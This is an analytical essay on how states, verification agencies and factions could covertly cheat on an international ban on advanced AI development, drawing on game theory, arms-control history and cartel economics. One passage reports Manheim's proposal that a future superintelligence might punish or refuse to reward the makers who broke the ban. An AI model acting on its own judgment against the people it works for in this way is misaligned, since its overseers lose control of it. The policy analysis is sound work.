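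This is a reason to add other benefits of membership. Members might get access to chips, permitted AI and trade that outsiders don't have, and these are worth more when most of the world belongs. These benefits attract members, but a covert defector keeps them until it is caught, so they deter cheating only if the other members would then take them away. If Gan's cheat lost benefits worth 2 on top of what it loses when its rival restarts, the chance of detection needed to make cheating unprofitable would fall from 32% to 17%.

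### When inspection is itself a threat

Rivals seldom agree to monitoring, however inexpensive and beneficial it might be. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that the main obstacle is the information inspections produce. Monitoring has to make a state's arms visible enough to show that it is complying, but not so visible that its security suffers. Where no level of monitoring does both, rivals keep arming even though both would save money by stopping. The information that shows compliance can also reveal targets or other military capabilities, according to *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar by Vaynman.

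Gan leaves the loss of secrecy out of his game. With a response window of 12 months, the two countries can agree as long as monitoring costs less than about 47 for each finding a month. Equipment and staff account for 27 of that. If the loss of secrecy added another 20 or more for each country, there would be no agreement, however well the inspectors did their work.

AI looks like a hard case for monitoring. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, and they argue that the difficulty lies in how this changes what states can learn about one another. According to an article in War on the Rocks that applies their argument to AI, the problem is most severe where states cannot monitor each other from outside and inspectors must enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. In a large data centre,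 the same chips may serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model at night, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell the difference may also learn the company's methods or how to attack the building. Stolen methods would help a lagging country catch up, which would shorten the response window that the inspections were meant to protect.

Past treaties give only limited reassurance about monitoring. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, found that oversight in arms control often increases with the risk of the weapon, though not consistently. It considers this lesson most feasible for AI in a mild form, with more compliance mechanisms for more capable systems rather than more intrusive inspections. A ban that must find a hidden project within months would probably need the intrusive kind. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book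 argues that domestic political changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can create uncertainty that makes arms control possible. If so, governments may be willing to open their data centres to inspection only in some years.

Better tools could ease the conflict. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would report only their general location, and limits on the data that can pass between groups of chips, which would make large-scale training inefficient but still let the chips answer users' questions. To check these limits, inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. Rerunning a sample of a company's work would reveal more, but it would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

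### Heavier punishments

When inspectors can't look closely, a treaty can rely more on punishing the cheats they find. If a cheat who is caught suffers a penalty B on top of the loss from an open race, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls to (T − C)/(T − R + B). In Gan's example, a penalty of 10 would lower the required chance from 32% to about 6%.

Penalties can only be raised so far, because inspectors can be wrong. With a penalty that large, a 5% chance of a false accusation would reduce an honest member's expected payoff by about 0.58, more than a third of what it gains from the agreement. Gan assumes that every finding is true. Severe punishments also tempt the other parties to ignore cheating, since imposing the punishment may hurt them too.

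Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction is a punishment of this kind. In Forethought's description, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and their chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its own data centres in a country such as Canada. If one side broke the deal, the other could stop its chips or destroy its data centres without attacking its territory. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the purpose is to undo the growth in compute since the deal began, so that a collapse would return both sides to roughly where they had started. Inspections normally threaten a state by revealing its targets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, but under this arrangement both states deliberately put their targets within reach.

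The threat to destroy compute has the same weakness as the threat to restart. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum essay on the AI Futures Project's proposal, notes that each side can destroy the other's compute only if it is willing to lose its own. A government whose economy ran on those data centres might hesitate to give them up over a suspected warehouse of hidden chips. The punishment would also miss the hidden chips, since a covert defector would be unlikely to keep them in Mongolia with the data centres.

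On the other hand, destroying the new compute could make a restart more believable, because a race with less compute would be slower and so probably safer. In Gan's example, the country that complied would rather wait than restart if an open race carried a 60% risk of catastrophe, but it would restart if destroying the data centres cut that risk to 50%.

All these punishments depend on someone finding the project in time. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a punishment that could work even if nobody did. He wants a broad public agreement that anyone who defects should lose more than they gained, and he expects the future superintelligence to enforce it. An AI that shared ordinary human values would understand treachery, and if it learned that its makers had broken the ban to build it, it might refuse to reward them or even punish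 them. If the AI did not share those values, building it would be even more foolish. In Gan's example, a government that saw at least a 22% chance of its own AI leaving it with nothing would not cheat, even if there were no inspectors.

Manheim recognises a gap in the proposal, which is that a government might build an AI that obeys it and disregards promises made to others. He considers such a system untrustworthy, expects it to be disastrous for its makers too, and hopes that most governments would not try to build one. But a covert defector would want an obedient AI, and a government confident enough to start a secret project would probably be confident that it could build one. Manheim also thinks it would be hard to keep the agreement out of the AI's training data, though training an AI on data that includes a norm does not ensure that it will follow the norm. He claims only that the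 proposal would shift incentives "at least marginally".

Developers could try to build in the same restraint deliberately. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse to help break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. This training would help most in legal models that a cheat might use for its research, because a government secretly training its own model could leave it out.

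## Is whoever runs the verification best placed to cheat?

Gan assumes that any finding about a secret project is truthful and public. That is a fair assumption about a state that its rivals inspect, but a less safe one about a state or agency that helps run the inspections, because it may be able to influence the findings about itself. A party with that influence is better placed to cheat than an ordinary member. A state gains much less from inspecting a rival that inspects it just as closely.

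The Roman poet Juvenal imagined a husband who locks up his wife and sets guards over her. He asked who would guard the guards, and added that the wife would start with them. The economist Leonid Hurwicz titled his 2007 Nobel lecture "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?" He had helped found mechanism design, the study of how to write rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result. Designers usually assume that players will make only legal moves, but players can cheat, and so can the people whose job is to stop them. Appointing a second guardian to watch the first raises the same question about the second. Hurwicz thought the chain could end with people whose own values led them to enforce the rules honestly. Another possibility is for two rivals to inspect each other, since each has a selfish reason to guard the other.

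### What influence over the inspections is worth

On Gan's payoffs, undetected cheating is worth 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If q is the chance that the rival finds out in time and restarts, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2q.

If the chance of detection is 32%, cheating is worth 2.5, the same as complying. If the cheat's influence over the inspections halves that chance to 16%, cheating is worth about 2.85. If it removes the chance altogether, cheating is worth 3.2, the same as with no inspections.

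A verifier could get this benefit by delaying a finding, which has the same effect as burying it. The table uses the deterrent rate of monitoring and the 12-month response window from the start of Gan's pause.

| Delay the verifier can impose on findings about itself | Chance that the rival learns in time | Payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 2.50 |
| 3 months | 25% | 2.65 |
| 6 months | 17% | 2.82 |
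| 12 months | 0% | 3.20 |

The same six-month delay is worth more a year into the pause, because the window has shrunk to 8.6 months and the delay leaves only 2.6 months of it. Even at the faster inspection rate needed for deterrence by then, the chance of timely discovery is 11% and cheating is worth 2.96.

Delays of this kind are easy to justify. In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, an error of 0.25% in counting the world's chips would be as large as the covert project. Someone has to decide whether such a gap is a clerical mistake or a hidden data centre, and a verifier checking its own records can always delay that decision by asking for a recount.

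The people who run the system also know what it misses. A published supplement from the AI Futures Project gives a range for how much compute a Chinese effort could divert, but this would help a smuggler far less than knowing which warehouses nobody visited and which sales records did not add up. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI from three types of nuclear agreement, recommends building an initial, incomplete system whose gaps the parties could close quickly once they had the political will. Until the parties closed those gaps, the system's operators would know where they were. If a cheat used that knowledge to avoid the methods that produce half of all findings, the chance of discovery would fall to 17%, the same as with a six-month delay.

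A verifier may also lawfully hold much of what a secret project needs. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes rerunning declared computations as a check. If 200 million H100-equivalents were in use worldwide, rerunning 1% of the work would take about 2 million chips' worth of computing power, more than the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a covert Chinese project. To cheat, a verifier would only have to lie about what the chips were being used for, since it would already hold them openly.

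The verifying body would also have ideas and experts. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, each government sets up a secure channel for researchers to report forbidden methods they discover by accident, and the reports go to a research division of the agreement's technical body. That division could end up with the world's best collection of forbidden algorithms. The agreement could hardly work without this expertise, since inspectors need to understand forbidden research to recognise it.

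Finally, a verifier knows better than anyone that no rival is racing. This advantage is more doubtful, because the same knowledge can make a state less inclined to cheat. Take a state with the ordinary 32% chance of being caught and the same chance of catching its rival. If the rival is secretly racing, complying is worth about 0.73 and racing is worth 1.0, so the state gains 0.27 by racing too. If the rival is complying, the state gains nothing by cheating, so knowing that the rival complies makes it less inclined to cheat. A verifier that nobody could catch would also gain 0.27 by racing against a racing rival, but it would gain 0.70 by cheating on a compliant one, so the same knowledge makes it more inclined to cheat. On Gan's payoffs, the effect reverses when the chance of being caught is about 19%. In a stag hunt, even a verifier that nobody could catch would lose by cheating on a compliant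 rival.

### Who would check whom?

Scher and colleagues propose giving most of the power to the two strongest states, the United States and China, and having each check the other. The two form an Executive Council, which other states might join later. The council oversees the technical body, and either member can veto that body's decisions. Training runs between the two compute thresholds need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Each country also runs its own verification effort, and the technical body must pass everything it receives to both countries, unfiltered.

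These rules make it hard for a council member to suppress a finding about itself once the other side has the data, but easier to prevent the finding. The council must agree by consensus to any challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected undeclared site. Neither the article on the council nor the one on these inspections makes a member stand aside when the site is its own, so the United States could block a visit to Nevada and China could block one to Sichuan. No other party has that power. The draft also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that matter to national security. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, which may well exceed the 16-chip limit. A government would also be most likely to put a secret project in those places.

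Vetoing a visit would itself be evidence of cheating, but its strength would depend on how often honest states also refuse. Suppose China thinks there is a 10% chance that an American site hides a forbidden project, and that a guilty government would always refuse a visit. If an innocent government would refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to 69%. If innocent governments refuse half the time, to protect military secrets, it rises only to 18%. A cheat with a veto would therefore benefit from a history of refusals made for legitimate reasons. China would still have its satellites and spies, and the draft permits a party with credible evidence to sabotage or attack a project as a last resort, with the council reviewing the action afterwards. But evidence strong enough to justify a visit may be far too weak to justify an air strike.

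*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts an international agency in charge instead. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority can order a challenge inspection, so no state could block one alone. Exemptions for training above the limit need two thirds of the votes. The leading states lose their veto, but the agency's staff gain power. They can demand copies of a model during training, and they keep what they learn about declared runs confidential unless they decide that a run breaks the treaty. A member that suspected the staff of favouring somebody would therefore have little information with which to check their decisions.

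Plan A has no central verifier. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, write that it "would not create a single global regulator"; each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could verify what the others were doing. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes American auditors in Chinese data centres and chip factories, and Chinese auditors in American ones. A government cannot easily suppress a finding that its rival has made. Each government would still lawfully hold a great many chips and models, but its rival would be watching them. The main advantage of a verifier that would remain under Plan A is knowing what the system misses, and both governments would have that knowledge.

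Plan A gives no one the job of settling disputes about a finding. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the proposal covers how each side could see and destroy the other's compute, but has no procedure for deciding what to do before that point. In reply, one of Plan A's authors called the arrangement "relatively structureless" and said that it would still improve on the status quo. A covert defector would have no tribunal to delay or capture, but would also face no ruling that would push a hesitant rival into acting. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that questions of relative power, including the inspection of military-linked infrastructure, remain even if both governments fear the same catastrophe.

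### The two verifiers against everyone else

Mutual inspection protects the United States and China from each other but does less for India or Brazil. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, other parties can ask for a challenge inspection, but both council members must agree, and the guarantee of unfiltered information covers only those two. Under Plan A, Alexander expects other countries to join as observers with almost no voting power, in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

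The two verifiers could therefore cheat together. In the earlier example of five equal states, where total control is worth 1, two verifiers that raced jointly and split control would get 0.5 each. A verifier that cheated alone would get 1 if it succeeded, but only 0.2 if its partner discovered the attempt and all five states raced. Cheating together is better if the partner has more than a 62.5% chance of discovering a solo attempt, so very good mutual inspection makes collusion relatively more attractive.

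A commenter under *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* expects something similar from any plan of this kind. He argues that for every version that spreads power widely, there is another that differs only in letting the governments carrying it out keep the power, and that they would always prefer that one. One reply was that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would still be much less bad than a single dictator. Collusion also requires each partner to believe that the other will not seize the finished system, and two governments that trusted each other that much would have little need for inspectors. The danger is probably greatest if relations between the two governments improve a great deal while their relations with other countries do not.

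### Spying through the inspections in Iraq

The best-known case of a state exploiting its part in inspections comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments and relied on them for intelligence and equipment. In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in *The Washington Post* that American intelligence services had used the inspection teams for three years as cover for agents and eavesdropping equipment, and had listened to the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM. His sources were American government employees and documents describing the classified operation.

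UNSCOM itself eavesdropped to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons, so the line between inspecting and spying was already blurred. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it, and UNSCOM never went back. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a commission whose inspectors worked for the United Nations rather than being on loan from governments.

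The case is good evidence that a powerful member can use inspections to collect more information than verification needs, and that the heads of the agency may not know. It does not show a verifier breaking the ban. The disarmament terms bound Iraq, the United States was not inspecting itself, and nobody has suggested that it used the access to build the weapons the inspectors were looking for.

Under an AI ban, inspectors from the lagging country could still copy methods used in the leader's data centres, giving their own government's secret project a better starting position. In the simplest version of Gan's formula, where a follower's own research runs at a constant speed, doubling the rate at which it learns from the leader cuts the time it needs to catch up from 12 months to about 8. With the same monitoring, the chance of timely discovery falls from 32% to 23%, and cheating becomes worth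 2.69. The leader would have less to learn from the follower's data centres, so this kind of spying is more useful to the country that is behind.

Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and would let both sides approve the members of a challenge team. These rules would stop a careless inspector more reliably than they would stop the kind of equipment Gellman described, which had a second purpose besides monitoring. Kokotajlo would like American and Chinese officials to work together as the Allies did in the Second World War, but he does not expect closer relations to end the spying. He points out that the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project at the time.

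### Why the verifier may be badly placed

Every other state suspects the one with the most influence over inspections. If Chinese intelligence alone had a 32% chance of discovering an American project in time, the United States would gain nothing from its influence over the joint inspectors. Scher and colleagues' draft includes separate verification efforts for this reason. Separate verification works less well if one country's intelligence services are much better than the other's, and it doesn't protect smaller states unless they have spies of their own.

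A verifier with a mixed staff also has trouble keeping secrets. Suppose 100 people could notice that the agency's chips are doing forbidden work. If each independently has a 0.4% chance of telling an outsider during the response window, the chance that at least one does is 33%, enough to make cheating unprofitable in Gan's example. Scher and colleagues' draft protects informants who go either to the coalition or directly to a government, and it requires states to offer them asylum. The direct route to a government would matter a great deal if the coalition's own staff were the culprits. But whoever cheated would choose loyal people and tell most of them very little. If only ten could recognise what was going on, the chance of a leak would be about 4%.

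A more basic difficulty for an agency is that it might be unable to use a lead. In Gan's formulas, an undetected cheat that ends up with a share k of the control over AI gets 3.2k. A state that already has half of the control under the ban gets 2.5 by complying, so it gains by cheating only if it expects to end up with more than 78%. An agency that starts with no share gets only 0.7 by complying, so it would need just over 22%. Even that may be out of reach. The agency has no army or chip factories, and it depends on governments for its funding, electricity and the land its computers stand on. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the council can also dismiss its director. A true superintelligence under the agency's control might make up for all of this, but a model six months ahead of everyone else's would not.

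### The atomic plants of 1946

The weakness that keeps an agency from using a lead also makes it a target, because the country hosting its data centre could seize the centre. American planners faced this problem when designing an international authority for atomic energy. Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, appeared in March 1946. It was named after Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, who led its board of consultants. The board's leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

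The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police a ban while nations ran the dangerous plants. They wanted an international authority to control uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The authority would also do research, partly so that its staff would know enough to recognise a violation. The plan deliberately gave the verifier the materials, the plants and the experts.

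The authority would spread its plants among nations to keep any one country from profiting by a seizure. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would give other countries clear warning, and they would have similar plants on their soil. The arrangement was meant to keep any country from being far ahead if the authority failed.

The plan never took effect. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union saw the proposed verifier as an instrument of the leading state and refused the plan. It objected, among other things, that the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working and that America's allies would have a majority in the authority.

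Dispersal would carry over to AI only in part. If an agency spread 10 million chips equally among five countries, a government that seized the data centre on its territory would get 2 million and leave 8 million for the others. But while soldiers at the gate of a plant are easy to see, a host could secretly gain access to the chips through their software, and its rivals would not know to take over theirs. Scher and colleagues do not propose dispersal. Under their plan, large data centres would stay where they are and in private hands, so most of the chips would remain in the countries that lead the verification. A more direct remedy is to share control of the chips so that neither side could redirect them alone, as in the mutually verified data centre proposed in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

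### A faction with access to both

A faction with members in both the verification agency and a leading state might combine the agency's knowledge of where the monitoring is weak with the state's ability to use a lead in AI. The agency could not easily use a lead itself, and the state has a rival watching it. The American operation in Iraq was similar, since the people involved had the inspectors' access and the backing of a national intelligence service. For an AI project, such a faction might consist of a few inspectors on loan, the officials they report to at home and the managers of a military data centre.

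Leading the technical body would also help a faction cheat. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the body's Director-General change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days before the council has to approve the change. In that time, 500,000 H100s at their rated speed could perform more than a thousand times the 10^24 operations that the draft normally allows. The director could not arrange this alone, because either council member can veto the change, and both countries' inspectors have to approve each monitored run below the normal limit. A faction would therefore need accomplices in several places, any of whom could reveal the plan.

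The project would also have to hide from its own government, which has more means of finding it than any foreign inspector. The government's promises to its rivals might be sincere, so spies who learned its leaders' intentions would learn nothing about the project. Those leaders might have as much to fear from the project as any foreign power, since people who secretly control a superintelligence would not need to obey them.

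Suppose the government finds the project, which it is then bound to report and halt. The faction has already paid for the development, which costs 0.8 in Gan's example, so carrying on in secret is now worth 4.0 if nobody finds out and 1.8 if the rival does, against 2.5 for reporting the project and returning to compliance. The chance of discovery needed to keep the government honest rises from 32% to 68%, so a government that would not have started a secret project might still keep one it found.

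## How does the incentive compare with cheating in a cartel?

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to sell less, or charge more, than they would if they competed. They all gain when they all hold back, but any one could gain more by secretly selling extra while the rest keep the price up. A covert defector from an AI ban is in much the same position. Cartels are far better documented than AI bans, because economists have studied them for decades and lawsuits have exposed the internal records of several.

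### Why a secret seller does best in a loyal cartel

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), Stigler treated it as well established that a cartel member who can secretly break the agreement will earn more than one who keeps it. The cartel holds the price well above the cost of making one more unit, so a single firm can win customers with a small discount and keep most of the margin on those sales. If every member did this, the price would fall and the margin would disappear.

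Suppose five firms sell the same good, the price is 1 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. The firms earn the most together by selling 0.5 units in total, or 0.1 each. The price is then 0.5 and each firm earns 0.05. If four firms keep to 0.1, the fifth does best by selling 0.3, which lowers the price to 0.3 and earns it 0.09. If all five compete, each sells one sixth of a unit at a price of one sixth and earns 0.028.

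The table shows one firm's choices when some of the other four compete, selling a sixth of a unit each, and the rest keep to 0.1 units each. The temptations are calculated from unrounded profits.

| Other firms competing | Profit from cheating | Profit from complying | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.028 |
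| 0 | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.040 |

As the other members of a cartel comply, the reward for cheating roughly triples and the temptation to cheat rises ninefold. In the earlier example of five equal states, the temptation rose fourfold, but only if each state saw the ban purely as a division of power. The cartel needs no such condition, because a first cheat creates no shared danger for its members and each extra unit sells for more when the others limit their output.

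### How patience keeps a cartel together

If the five firms met in the market only once, they would all cheat. But they meet repeatedly, and firms that discover cheating can stop complying. In a strategy that the economist James Friedman analysed, every firm complies until one cheats, and then they all compete permanently.

Whether this threat works depends on how much the firms care about the future. Economists measure that with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. A firm that always complies gets 0.05 in every period, worth 0.05/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets 0.09 once and 0.028 in every later period. Complying is at least as good when

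0.05/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.09 + 0.028δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (0.09 − 0.05)/(0.09 − 0.028) ≈ 0.64.

In the notation used for states, this is (T − C)/(T − R), which is also the probability of timely detection that Gan's inspectors need. A cartel, however, can deter cheating even if it discovers it only afterwards, provided its members are patient enough.

A cartel is harder to sustain with more members. The required discount factor, δ, is 0.53 with two firms, 0.64 with five and 0.75 with ten. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) gives the condition for a market in which a cheat can take all the customers for one period, after which no firm makes any profit. In that market, δ must be at least 1 − 1/n with n firms, or 0.8 with five.

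A period is the time a cheat has before the others respond. In the five-firm example, a firm that values next year's profit at 80% of this year's would still comply if the others took almost two years to detect cheating, since 0.8 squared is 0.64. Cartels can therefore survive with fairly slow monitoring.

### Leaving openly and cheating secretly

A firm can also profit from a cartel by staying outside it. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel and set the price, while the outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. In the model, outsiders always earn more than members because they get the high price without restricting their output.

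It might seem that every member would leave, but d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that when the number of firms is finite, there is always a cartel size at which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In their example, where a firm's costs rise with the square of its output, that size is three whenever the industry has at least four firms. For an industry of five, their formulas give these profits:

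| Firms in the cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | – |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.177 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.136 |

One firm gains by leaving the full cartel, because its profit rises from 0.167 to 0.177. A second gains slightly by following it. A third stays, because if it left, the two remaining members would set a lower price and its profit would fall from 0.137 to 0.136.

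This stability depends on the other members seeing who has left. If a member of the three-firm cartel secretly exceeded its quota while its partners kept to theirs, it would earn 0.142, more than it gets by complying or by leaving. Under an AI ban, an open holdout likewise differs from a covert defector in that others can see it isn't complying.

### Punishing firms that did not cheat

Members of a cartel often cannot see one another's sales. They notice when customers leave or the price drops, but either could be bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares their problem to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds but loses 40% may just be unlucky after 50 rounds, but has good reason to suspect the die after 1,000. With a fair die, a player would do that badly about 8% of the time over 50 rounds and almost never over 1,000.

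Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) explains how a cartel can last when its only evidence of cheating is the market price, which also moves with demand that the firms can't observe directly. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. In the model, no firm ever cheats, and they all know that a low price must come from weak demand. They must still go through with the price war, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

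In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore have a price war about once a year and spend a fifth of their time punishing one another, even though none of them has cheated.

A cartel can recover from such mistakes because it can end a price war. States that answered a false alarm by racing might be unable to stop again, since each would fear what the others had learned in the meantime. If the chance of a false alarm were 2.5% a week, the first would come after 40 weeks on average. States in an AI ban would therefore need much better evidence than cartel members do before carrying out their main threat, which is to race.

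Economists have looked for these price wars in the records of the Joint Executive Committee, an American railway cartel of the 1880s. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain the cartel's prices. He rejected that explanation in favour of one in which the railways switched between colluding and competing. His estimates are close to the numbers in Green and Porter's example.

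The cause of the switches is less certain. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found some support for Green and Porter's theory. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, traced the unstable periods to unexpected shocks in commodity markets. In an older and simpler account, the economist Paul MacAvoy argued that the railway cartels failed because they could not prevent cheating.

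The railways may also have been too impatient to keep their agreement. *The JEC Revisited* argues that firms with heavy debts are less likely to keep a cartel agreement, and contrasts the railways with an express-delivery cartel whose members were all creditors and which had no breakdowns in the same period. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a statistical study, similarly found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long a cartel lasted, but market interest rates did not. A government that expects to lose power soon, or to lose a war, may likewise care less about the future benefits of a ban than other governments suppose.

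### What cartels did about cheating

The Sugar Institute, a trade association of fourteen American refiners, operated from December 1927 until the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal in 1936. An executive at one of the refiners wrote more than 500 pages of candid notes on its meetings. Genesove and Mullin (2001) used these notes in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* to compare a working cartel with the theory.

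The institute made rules about credit, storage, delivery and damaged goods, because a refiner could disguise a discount in any of them. A refiner could, for example, ship perfect sugar to a favoured customer and invoice it as water-damaged. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, by Genesove and Mullin, explains that the rules were meant to make price cuts easier to detect. The institute never fixed prices or market shares. Its rules sometimes meant refusing buyers' requests. When large buyers in Buffalo asked for delivery by barge, the institute refused because it feared this would allow hidden discounts, even though the buyers would have paid the higher rail rate. The refiners' margins nevertheless rose by about 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds, which more than doubled their markup as a share of the price.

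Refiners did cheat, and the others usually tolerated it. When the institute uncovered an isolated violation, the refiner typically confessed, made excuses or blamed its broker, and stopped. If a violation continued, the others copied it, answering late deliveries with late deliveries. They threatened to abandon the rules altogether only in parts of the South, where cheating was widespread. Genesove and Mullin conclude that the refiners accepted some cheating to avoid punishing one another by mistake, which is the reverse of Green and Porter's solution.

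Tolerance made sense because a hidden discount took a few sales from the other refiners, who could match it the following week. The parties to an AI ban could likewise tolerate a late declaration or a slightly oversized cluster of chips, but waiting to respond to a project close to superintelligence would be too dangerous.

Cheating also ends fewer cartels than the theory might suggest. Levenstein and Suslow compared many statistical studies and assembled case studies of 19 industries. Average cartel duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the statistical studies, though many cartels collapsed within a year and others lasted for decades. In the case studies, cheating ended fewer than one in ten cartel episodes, while new competitors ended more than a third and disagreement over the terms ended about a quarter. Cheating plays a larger role in the statistical studies, but they count it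 together with disagreement, and the combined share ranges from 24% to 59%.

Levenstein and Suslow suspect that successful cartels invest so much in monitoring and organisation that cheating becomes a secondary problem. If so, the low figure is weak evidence of how strong the temptation would be without that effort. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* adds that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may cause cartels to break up, or it may be common in cartels that are already failing.

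These figures all come from cartels that left a record. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that most published estimates put the share of cartels that the authorities uncover at only 10% to 33%, although many of the estimates rest on old data. This is a reason to doubt that secret AI projects would leak, since a cartel depends on people in several rival firms keeping quiet for years. But a cartel can do most of its secret work in a hotel room, and a large AI project may be easier to detect because it needs chips, buildings and electricity.

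The vitamin cartels of the 1990s are the closest thing to an experiment. Roche, a Swiss drug company, and 20 other producers ran cartels in 16 vitamin products. Six collapsed in 1994 or 1995, and the other ten lasted until prosecutors intervened in 1999. In *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, Igami and Sugaya (2021) used data from the court cases to estimate demand and costs in four of these markets. They then calculated whether a member would have gained more from cheating until the next quarterly check than it would have lost in later profits.

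Igami and Sugaya assumed that firms valued each year's profits at about 80% of the previous year's. If so, the vitamin C cartel probably stopped being worth keeping in 1995, the year it collapsed, while the cartels in vitamins A and E and beta carotene remained worth keeping until 1999. The theory therefore correctly predicts which cartel would collapse in 1995, but this result depends on the 80% discount factor, which they chose as reasonable and did not measure.

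More than 20 Chinese firms had entered the vitamin C market by 1995, and growth in demand had slowed. Either change alone might not have destroyed the cartel, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course*. The reward for cheating had not risen, but members now had less future profit to lose by it. An AI ban could fail in the same way if countries outside it made steady progress, because its members would see less and less reason to protect it.

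### Who kept watch?

Cartels, like states, struggle to find a trustworthy verifier. Stigler calculated how much a firm could raise its sales through secret price cuts before its rivals could distinguish the gain from chance. With ten firms and 100 customers, it could gain about 50% if each rival watched only its own customers, but about 29% if the nine rivals pooled their information. He added that pooled information is less reliable when the cheat is one of the firms contributing to it.

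The vitamin producers dealt with this by comparing each firm's reported sales with government statistics on imports and exports. The check worked well because each firm made a given vitamin in only one or two plants, usually in its home country. No member could alter the figures, which customs officers had collected for other reasons. Electricity records and satellite pictures could provide a similar check under an AI ban, although neither shows what a chip is computing.

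Other cartels hired an outsider. Levenstein and Suslow describe how European cardboard producers sent regular reports on their orders, production and sales to Fides, a Swiss company that returned only the combined figures. In 2003 the European Commission found that AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy that took over part of Fides's business in 1993, had helped run a cartel in organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber. The consultancy organised meetings, kept the agreement in its safe and worked out which producers had departed from their quotas. The Commission fined it a symbolic €1,000.

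AC-Treuhand made no peroxides, so it could not take the cartel members' customers, which was the main way to profit from cheating. It might still have sold their secrets or favoured one client. An international AI agency would be in a similar position if it had no chips of its own, but not if it held millions of chips for checking other people's work.

The leading enforcer in OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, was also its largest producer. Levenstein and Suslow leave OPEC out of their survey because governments pursue political aims as well as profit, but those political aims make it a closer comparison for an AI ban. In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia supported the oil price by cutting its own output while other members exceeded their quotas. Its production fell from about 10 million barrels a day to less than 3 million in the summer of 1985. It then gave up and raised output, and within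 months the price had fallen by more than half.

Saudi Arabia could easily have cheated, and for years it bore much of the cost of others' cheating. The five-firm example suggests why. If one firm has 60% of the cartel's quota and the other four have 10% each, cheating adds only 0.01 to the large firm's profit of 0.15, because its extra sales lower the price of everything else it sells. Cheating triples a small firm's profit of 0.025. A verifier that already has most of what an agreement protects may therefore be less tempted to cheat than anyone else, even if it is better placed to do so. The comparison is weaker for AI, because selling more superintelligence would not lower the value of having it.

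### When cheating ends the game

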